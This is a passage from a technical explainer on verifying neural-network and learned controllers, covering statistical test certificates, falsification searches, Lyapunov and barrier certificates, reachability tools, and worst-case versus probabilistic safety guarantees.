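Repeating a test until it passes is also a form of selection. Von Rohr and colleagues design and validate new controllers until one passes. Hertneck and colleagues add runs and recalculate the bound until it reaches the target or they hit a maximum number of runs. Neither procedure adjusts δ for the number of attempts. In the reactor study, the lower bound on the success probability was exactly the required 99.00%, as one would expect from a rule that stops at the first pass. There is little doubt that the controller meets the requirement, because with about 45 failures in 34,980 runs, the exact 99% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is below 0.2%. With a smaller sample, the same practice could certify a bad controller.

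A tester who expects several attempts can split δ among them in advance, for example by using half for the first attempt, a quarter for the second, and so on. With ε = 1% and a total δ of 5%, the first attempt needs 368 clean runs, the second 437 and the third 505.

### Reused and dependent draws

Reusing the draws after a redesign is riskier. If developers retrain a network on the cases it failed, it may memorize them. A perfect score on the same 299 cases would then give no information about its failure rate on new cases.

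Reusing the same draws does limited damage if the developers learn only whether each controller passed and stop at the first pass. Each new controller then depends only on how many earlier ones were rejected, not on the particular draws, so 20 attempts count as 20 controllers in the formula. Once the developers have seen which cases failed, their next controller can depend on the draws themselves. There is then no such simple count, and they need new draws.

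Repeated runs on the same cart are not independent draws, and treating them as independent can invalidate a certificate. Suppose a controller always fails on 5% of carts and never on the rest. If the tester runs it 10 times on each of 30 carts, there is a 21% chance that all 300 runs succeed. Using the zero-failure rule, the tester would then certify a failure rate below 1% with a claimed confidence of 95%, although the true rate is 5%. With 300 different carts, the chance that every run succeeds is about one in five million. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow only one rollout per environment when the certificate is for the next run, and use repeated rollouts only for certificates about average performance.

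Dependence can also arise by accident. If 300 runs are split evenly across ten computers that all start from the same random seed, the runs contain only 30 different cases.

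## Can sampling bound the worst case, and what can?

A certificate from 299 clean draws limits how often the controller fails but not how badly, and more draws don't help unless the tester knows something else about the system. The argument has four steps:

1. A tester who simulates N draws sees the utility at N points and nowhere else.
2. If the controller fails in a region of probability p, all N draws miss that region with probability (1 − p)^N.
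3. When they all miss it, the results are exactly those of a system that never fails, so no calculation on the results can tell the two systems apart.
4. Without further assumptions, p can be as small as we like, and the failures can be as costly as we like.

For some systems, therefore, any rule that infers a worst-case guarantee from tests with no failures will be wrong nearly every time. For example, a million draws have a 99% chance of missing a failure region of probability 10⁻⁸.

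In the worked example, 1.15% of parameters give a cost above 25. A test of 100 draws has a 32% chance of missing them all, in which case the highest cost it finds is less than half the true worst case of 50.3. About 13,000 draws are enough to come within 1 of the true maximum with 95% probability, but calculating that number requires the cost formula. A tester without the formula would see a highest cost of about 49 and couldn't tell whether the cost rises to 50 or to 5 million between the draws.

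### How much smoothness helps

Real costs rarely jump from 49 to 5 million between neighbouring parameter values. If the tester knows how steeply the cost can change, simulating one parameter value also bounds the cost at nearby values.

In the worked example, the slope of the cost is 2c/(1 − c²)², which reaches about 5,000 at a = 1.89. Suppose the tester knows this limit and can compute exactly the cost averaged over x0. If the tester divides the range into cells of width 0.0004 and evaluates the cost at each midpoint, every parameter value is within 0.0002 of a tested one, so the worst case is at most 5,000 × 0.0002 = 1 above the highest cost on the grid. This takes 0.89/0.0004 = 2,225 points. Suppose we add a second parameter with the same range, and the cost changes by at most 5,000 times the larger of the two parameter changes. The grid then needs 2,225² points, or about 5 million. With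 ten parameters, it needs about 3 × 10³³.

A slope limit can also turn a certificate from random draws into a worst-case bound. After 299 draws, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 1% of parameters produce a cost above the highest in the test. With one parameter, any interval of such values is at most 0.0089 wide, so a slope limit of 5,000 means the cost can rise at most 5,000 × 0.0089 = 44.5 above that highest cost. If the highest cost is 42, its median value, the bound is 86.5. With two parameters, the region could be a square with sides of 0.089 in a corner of the parameter range, which allows a rise of 445.

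Other knowledge can help much more. If the tester knows that the cost increases with a over the whole range, a single evaluation at a = 1.89 gives the exact worst case. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) divides guarantees derived from data into those that are statistical, those that rely on a slope limit (a Lipschitz constant), and those that rely on structure, such as a cost that only increases.

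A useful slope limit is hard to obtain for a learned controller. Suppose one step of the closed loop can magnify a small difference between two states by a factor of up to 1.1. Over 100 steps, the guaranteed limit on the magnification is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, even if the real system usually shrinks differences. A slope estimated from the rollouts may be too low, because the steepest part may lie between the draws. If the range of a ended at 1.90, no finite limit would exist.

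### Bad runs behind good averages

*Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) looked for hidden failures in two small benchmark tasks. In the first, a weak motor has to swing up a pendulum and hold it upright. The reward at each step is at most zero and falls as the angle from upright, the speed or the motor's effort increases. In the second, a moving cart has to swing up a pole and balance it.

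For each task, they trained a deep network with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then fitted simpler controllers to the network's behaviour and tuned them for a high mean return (total reward). One was a network with a single layer of 10 or 25 neurons. The others were short algebraic formulas, which engineers often prefer because formulas are readable. For the pendulum, they also tested a formula that Landajuela and colleagues published in 2021.

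Cyranka and colleagues varied the simulator's time step and its numerical scheme, the rule for computing the next state, rather than masses or lengths. They trained the pendulum controllers with the semi-implicit Euler scheme, which updates the velocity and then uses the new value to update the angle. The explicit Euler scheme updates the angle with the old velocity. Both schemes approximate the same physical pendulum. The table gives mean returns over 100 runs at the original time step, and the return of the worst run found on the training simulator, which lasted 1,000 steps instead of the usual 200.

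| Pendulum controller | Mean, training scheme | Mean, explicit scheme | Worst run found, training scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −426 |
| Small network | −157 | −304 | −927 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −874 |
| New formulas (two versions) | −165 and −207 | −659 and −604 | −9,870 |

The published formula does as well as the deep network on the training simulator, but with the explicit scheme the formula's mean return is five times worse than the network's.

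Cyranka and colleagues looked for the worst runs with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search. It simulates runs from a cloud of initial states and gradually moves the cloud towards the states with the largest total penalty. They call a run persistent if it never comes within a set distance of the target.

The −9,870 in the last row is the return of a pendulum that hangs straight down for the whole run, 1,000 times −π². Every term in the new formulas contains either the sine of the angle or the velocity, so the formulas apply no torque to a pendulum hanging straight down at rest. Random sampling has zero probability of drawing exactly that initial state.

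Rounding errors could make a simulated run look bad when the exact run is not, so Cyranka and colleagues proved that the bad runs exist. They used interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with an interval certain to contain its exact value. The intervals widen with each step, and one proof for a 1,000-step run needed numbers with 163 binary digits, three times the usual precision.

They used a different proof for periodic orbits, which are runs that repeat forever. They wrote each orbit as a system of equations in which each state follows from the previous one and the first follows from the last. They then used interval arithmetic to show that a correction step similar to Newton's method maps a small ball near an approximate solution into itself and brings all the ball's points closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the ball therefore contains exactly one true solution.

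The published formula has periodic orbits with the explicit scheme at the original time step of 0.05 seconds, and with both schemes at four shorter steps down to 0.001 seconds. Shorter steps approximate the real motion more closely, so the orbits probably belong to the pendulum itself, and the coarse training simulator failed to reproduce them. One of the new formulas has a periodic orbit even on the simulator used to train it. On these orbits the pendulum never settles, so its total reward decreases without limit.

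For the cart-pole, the search penalized both speed and a fallen pole, and runs lasted 2,000 steps even if the cart left its track. The table gives the highest total penalty found for each controller, where negative values are good.

| Simulator | Formula | Small network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, 0.01 s (training) | 29,878 | 521 | −227 |
| Semi-implicit, 0.01 s | 41,447 | 2,684,697 | −307 |
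| Explicit, 0.005 s | 8,694 | 2,344 | 1,182 |
| Semi-implicit, 0.005 s | 11,204 | 798,442 | 396,075 |

Cyranka and colleagues conclude that deep networks are more robust than formulas and suggest that robustness increases with the number of parameters in the controller. The mean returns in both tasks support this, but the worst runs for the cart-pole support it less clearly. With the semi-implicit scheme, the small network has the worst run at both time steps, and in the last row the deep network's worst run is 35 times as bad as the formula's. The study also covers only two tasks and a few controllers.

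Proofs were hardest for the deep networks. Cyranka and colleagues proved that the cart-pole has periodic orbits under its deep network controller, which they believe is the first such proof for a deep network controller. These orbits are only small wobbles near the upright position. The researchers could not prove the penalties of the controller's long bad runs, because the intervals became too wide after repeated passes through layers of 400 and 300 neurons.

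### What a failed search proves

Cyranka and colleagues' search is a form of falsification. A falsifier uses the score of each run to decide where to look next, so it can find failures that random draws would almost never hit. In the worked example, a search that keeps adjusting *a* to increase the cost reaches the worst case at 1.89 after a few steps from almost anywhere in the range.

A single confirmed failure proves that the controller is not safe for the whole set. If the search finds no failure, one may still exist, because the four-step argument applies to any method that only runs simulations. A directed search works well when scores get worse near a failure. If a network fails only in an interval of width 10⁻⁶ and scores normally on both sides, the scores don't guide the search toward that interval. Cyranka and colleagues found no stable periodic orbit for the deep pendulum network,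 but that does not rule one out.

Verification software often tries falsification first because finding one bad run can avoid attempting an impossible proof. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe this approach in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* for CORA, one of the tools in an annual competition for verifying systems with neural controllers. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA rechecks it with a method that accounts for numerical errors. Otherwise it tries to prove the specification for the whole set.

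### Structured singular values

To bound the worst case, a method has to cover every parameter value in the set, including those nobody simulates. Control engineers have used structured singular value analysis to do this for linear systems since the 1980s. The analyst separates the closed loop into a known part and the uncertain deviations from nominal, and scales the deviations so that each lies between −1 and 1. The structured singular value, μ, measures how close the worst combination of deviations comes to making the loop unstable. If μ is below 1, the loop is stable for every combination. If μ is above 1, stability is guaranteed only when all the ranges shrink by a factor of μ.

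In the worked example, the multiplier c is 0.545 when a is at the midpoint of its range, so the loop becomes unstable if c rises by 0.455. Varying a over its range changes c by at most 0.445, so μ = 0.445/0.455 = 0.98. Because μ is below 1, every machine in the range is stable.

If the motor strength b also varies between 0.8 and 1.2, as in the earlier example, the largest deviation in c is 0.445 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.625, so μ = 1.37. The analysis therefore finds the instability that one-at-a-time tests missed. The controller is still stable for every combination within the inner 73% of both ranges.

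Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, so software computes upper and lower bounds. An upper bound below 1 still proves stability. The analyst also has to put the neural network into linear form. For example, a ReLU neuron passes positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, so the analyst can treat it as an uncertain gain between 0 and 1. This adds one uncertain quantity per neuron and allows combinations of gains that the real network cannot produce. For a large network, the analysis may therefore fail to prove stability even if the controller is stable.

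### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If each step shrinks V by at least a fixed percentage for every parameter in the set, the system converges to its target for all of them.

V = x² works for this example. Each step multiplies it by c², which is at most 0.9801, so the total cost is at most x0²/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50.3·x0². This bound holds for every a in the range and every initial state, even if a changes during the run, and deriving it requires no simulation. It is exact at a = 1.89.

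*Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability* (2021) applies the idea to neural controllers of nonlinear systems whose parameters vary within known limits. It uses a Lyapunov function to derive the largest slope the network may have and a region of initial states from which the system is certain to converge. A training algorithm then searches for the network with the best long-run utility among those that keep this guarantee. The paper demonstrates the method on a single example.

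A barrier certificate is a function that proves the system avoids unsafe states. It never increases along any trajectory and is lower at every initial state than at any unsafe state, so no trajectory can lead from an initial state to an unsafe one. As Samari and colleagues explain, this method doesn't require dividing the state space into cells, whose number usually grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

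The difficulty is finding a suitable function. For nonlinear systems, as Samari and colleagues also point out, failing to find a certificate does not prove the system unsafe. Relaxing the conditions can help, for example by letting the function increase by a limited amount at individual steps as long as it has no net increase over any k consecutive steps.

### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis computes a set for each time that contains every state the system could be in. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for all initial states and parameter values included at the start. The tester can include an uncertain parameter by treating it as an extra state variable that never changes.

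The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones. Suppose x0 in the worked example lies between −1 and 1. The next state, a·x − 0.9x, then lies between −0.99 and 0.99. A program that computes the intervals for a·x and 0.9x separately and then subtracts them gets −2.79 to 2.79, because it treats the two copies of x as independent. After ten steps, its interval extends to about ±28,600, while the true limit is ±0.90. Better tools track how the quantities depend on each other, for example with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval for the remaining error.

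All four tools in the 2026 competition (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) compute reachable sets. They worked on the same 12 benchmarks as in the previous year, which *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) covers. These are three of them:

| Benchmark | Hidden layers | Initial set | To be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 3 with 20 neurons each | four variables, each within 0.02 or 0.03 | reaches a target region within 5 s |
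| Unicycle model of a car | 1 with 500 neurons | position within 0.05 in each direction, heading and speed within 0.01 | reaches a target region within 10 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 with 20 neurons each, in nine networks | a range of encounters | no near collision |

The car starts about 10 units from its target, in a square with sides of only 0.05. Covering a square with sides of 1 would take 400 such proofs, and covering all headings as well would take about 250,000.

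These networks are tiny compared with vision-language-action models, which can have billions of weights. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying a neural network is NP-complete even without a physical system attached, and that current methods cannot handle the very large networks used in many real applications. To offset the growth in computing time, CROWN-Reach splits the initial set into smaller parts and processes them in parallel, partly on graphics processors.

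A tool may also verify a slightly different system from the one in the benchmark. In the competition, the network reads the state at fixed intervals, such as every 0.2 seconds for the car, and keeps its command constant between readings. Immrax can only analyse controllers that react continuously, so its proofs apply to a version of each benchmark without this delay.

### Collision probabilities from every starting state

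The methods described so far prove that an event can never happen. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead bounds its probability from every starting state. The paper studies nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 neurons, that tell a pilot to climb, descend or carry on when another aircraft approaches. In its model, the other aircraft is equally likely to accelerate up, down or not at all each second. The pilot's aircraft responds one second late and accelerates against the advice 20% of the time.

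The method, a form of probabilistic model checking, has four steps:

1. Divide the possible altitudes and climb rates, at each remaining time, into cells.
2. For each cell, use a verification tool to find every piece of advice that the network could give somewhere in the cell.
3. Work backwards from the moment of possible collision. In each cell, assume the worst possible advice and, for each random outcome, the worst cell that the aircraft could reach.
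4. Split the cells where these assumptions make the most difference, and repeat.

This gives an upper limit on the probability of a near collision from any state in a cell. The limit depends heavily on the number of cells. In a simplified version where the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second, 340,000 cells gave a useless limit of 100%, while 12 million cells gave 2.7%. For the full problem, Katz and colleagues proved that the probability is below 6.05% from every starting state with 40 seconds to go. The computation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

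The true worst probability may be lower. When both aircraft start in level flight, the limit is 4.7%, which Katz and colleagues describe as close to estimates from plain simulation. The analysis also exposed an error in how they had generated the networks. In the worst case, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of network inputs, so the method suits controllers that take a few physical measurements as inputs, but not those that work from camera images.

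### A correct proof about the wrong model

Every proof in this section applies to a set of equations, and a controller that works on those equations can still fail on the real system. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained two small networks to balance a real pole on a cart, one using a detailed model of the laboratory equipment and the other using a simplified linear model without friction. The network trained on the linear model balanced the pole in simulations of both models but failed on the real cart.

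Even a correct proof that this network balances the pole on the linear model could have been useless. Checking the cart's position on the detailed model would have been more informative, because the cart moved slightly past its 0.2 m limit in that model.

A proof can cover some errors in the model if it includes ranges for the uncertain parameters, but wider ranges make the proof harder. It can also allow for effects the model leaves out by adding a disturbance of limited size, but someone then has to check the assumed limit on the real machine.

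### Is a small probability of failure acceptable?

Wu and colleagues base their finite-time guarantees on recorded disturbances and accept a certificate that holds with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. They argue that requiring safety under every possible disturbance can be so conservative that performance suffers or no certificate exists.

Katz and colleagues object that worst-case analysis marks a system as unsafe even if the failure is extremely unlikely. In their model, any particular sequence of 40 accelerations by the other aircraft has a probability below 10⁻¹⁹, yet the system fails a worst-case test if even one such sequence leads to a collision. They expect such a sequence to exist once the model allows realistic freedom of movement.

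Designing for the worst case also worsens average performance. When the worked example counts the controller's effort towards the cost, the mean cost is lowest at a gain of k = 1.17, while the worst-case cost is lowest at k = 1.445.

| Gain k | Mean cost | Cost of the worst machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.17 | 2.87 | 4.95 |
| 1.445 | 3.32 | 3.85 |

The owner of a large fleet would probably choose the first controller, but someone whose machine breaks beyond repair when the cost reaches 4 would choose the second.

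A small ε is harder to accept when failures are severe. A certificate of ε = 0.1% could apply to a dropped pole or a crashed aircraft, but one crash may outweigh the benefit of all the successful runs. Repeated use also makes a failure more likely. A controller that fails in 0.01% of runs has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 independent runs.

Even a probabilistic guarantee of safety over unlimited time requires a worst-case guarantee. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves this for systems with continuous equations and a bounded, closed set of safe states. The proof also assumes that the random disturbances have a known, limited range and that no part of that range has zero probability. Such a system can have a positive chance of staying safe forever only if the safe set contains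 a robust invariant set, which is a set of states that no permitted disturbance can make the system leave. Otherwise, some finite sequence of disturbances leads out of the safe set from every state in it, and such a sequence will eventually occur.

Their method therefore uses samples for only part of the guarantee. They first compute a robust invariant set from the known equations and the disturbance limits. They then use random samples of the disturbance to certify that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the system reaches this set within a limited time and stays safe until then.

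The test distribution is irrelevant when an adversary can choose the conditions. Cyranka and colleagues warn that someone who knows a controller's persistent bad runs could steer the system into one. In the original worked example, a saboteur who can change a machine's load within the permitted range would set a = 1.89 every time. The average cost would then be 50.3 instead of 2.86, no matter how rare machines with that value are in the fleet.

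An analysis can combine both kinds of guarantee. Katz and colleagues assume the worst about the starting state, for which they have no reliable distribution, and assign probabilities to the accelerations of the two aircraft. This would not protect against a hostile pilot in one of the aircraft. To cover that case, the analysis would also have to assume the worst accelerations for the hostile aircraft, and only the other aircraft's response would remain random.
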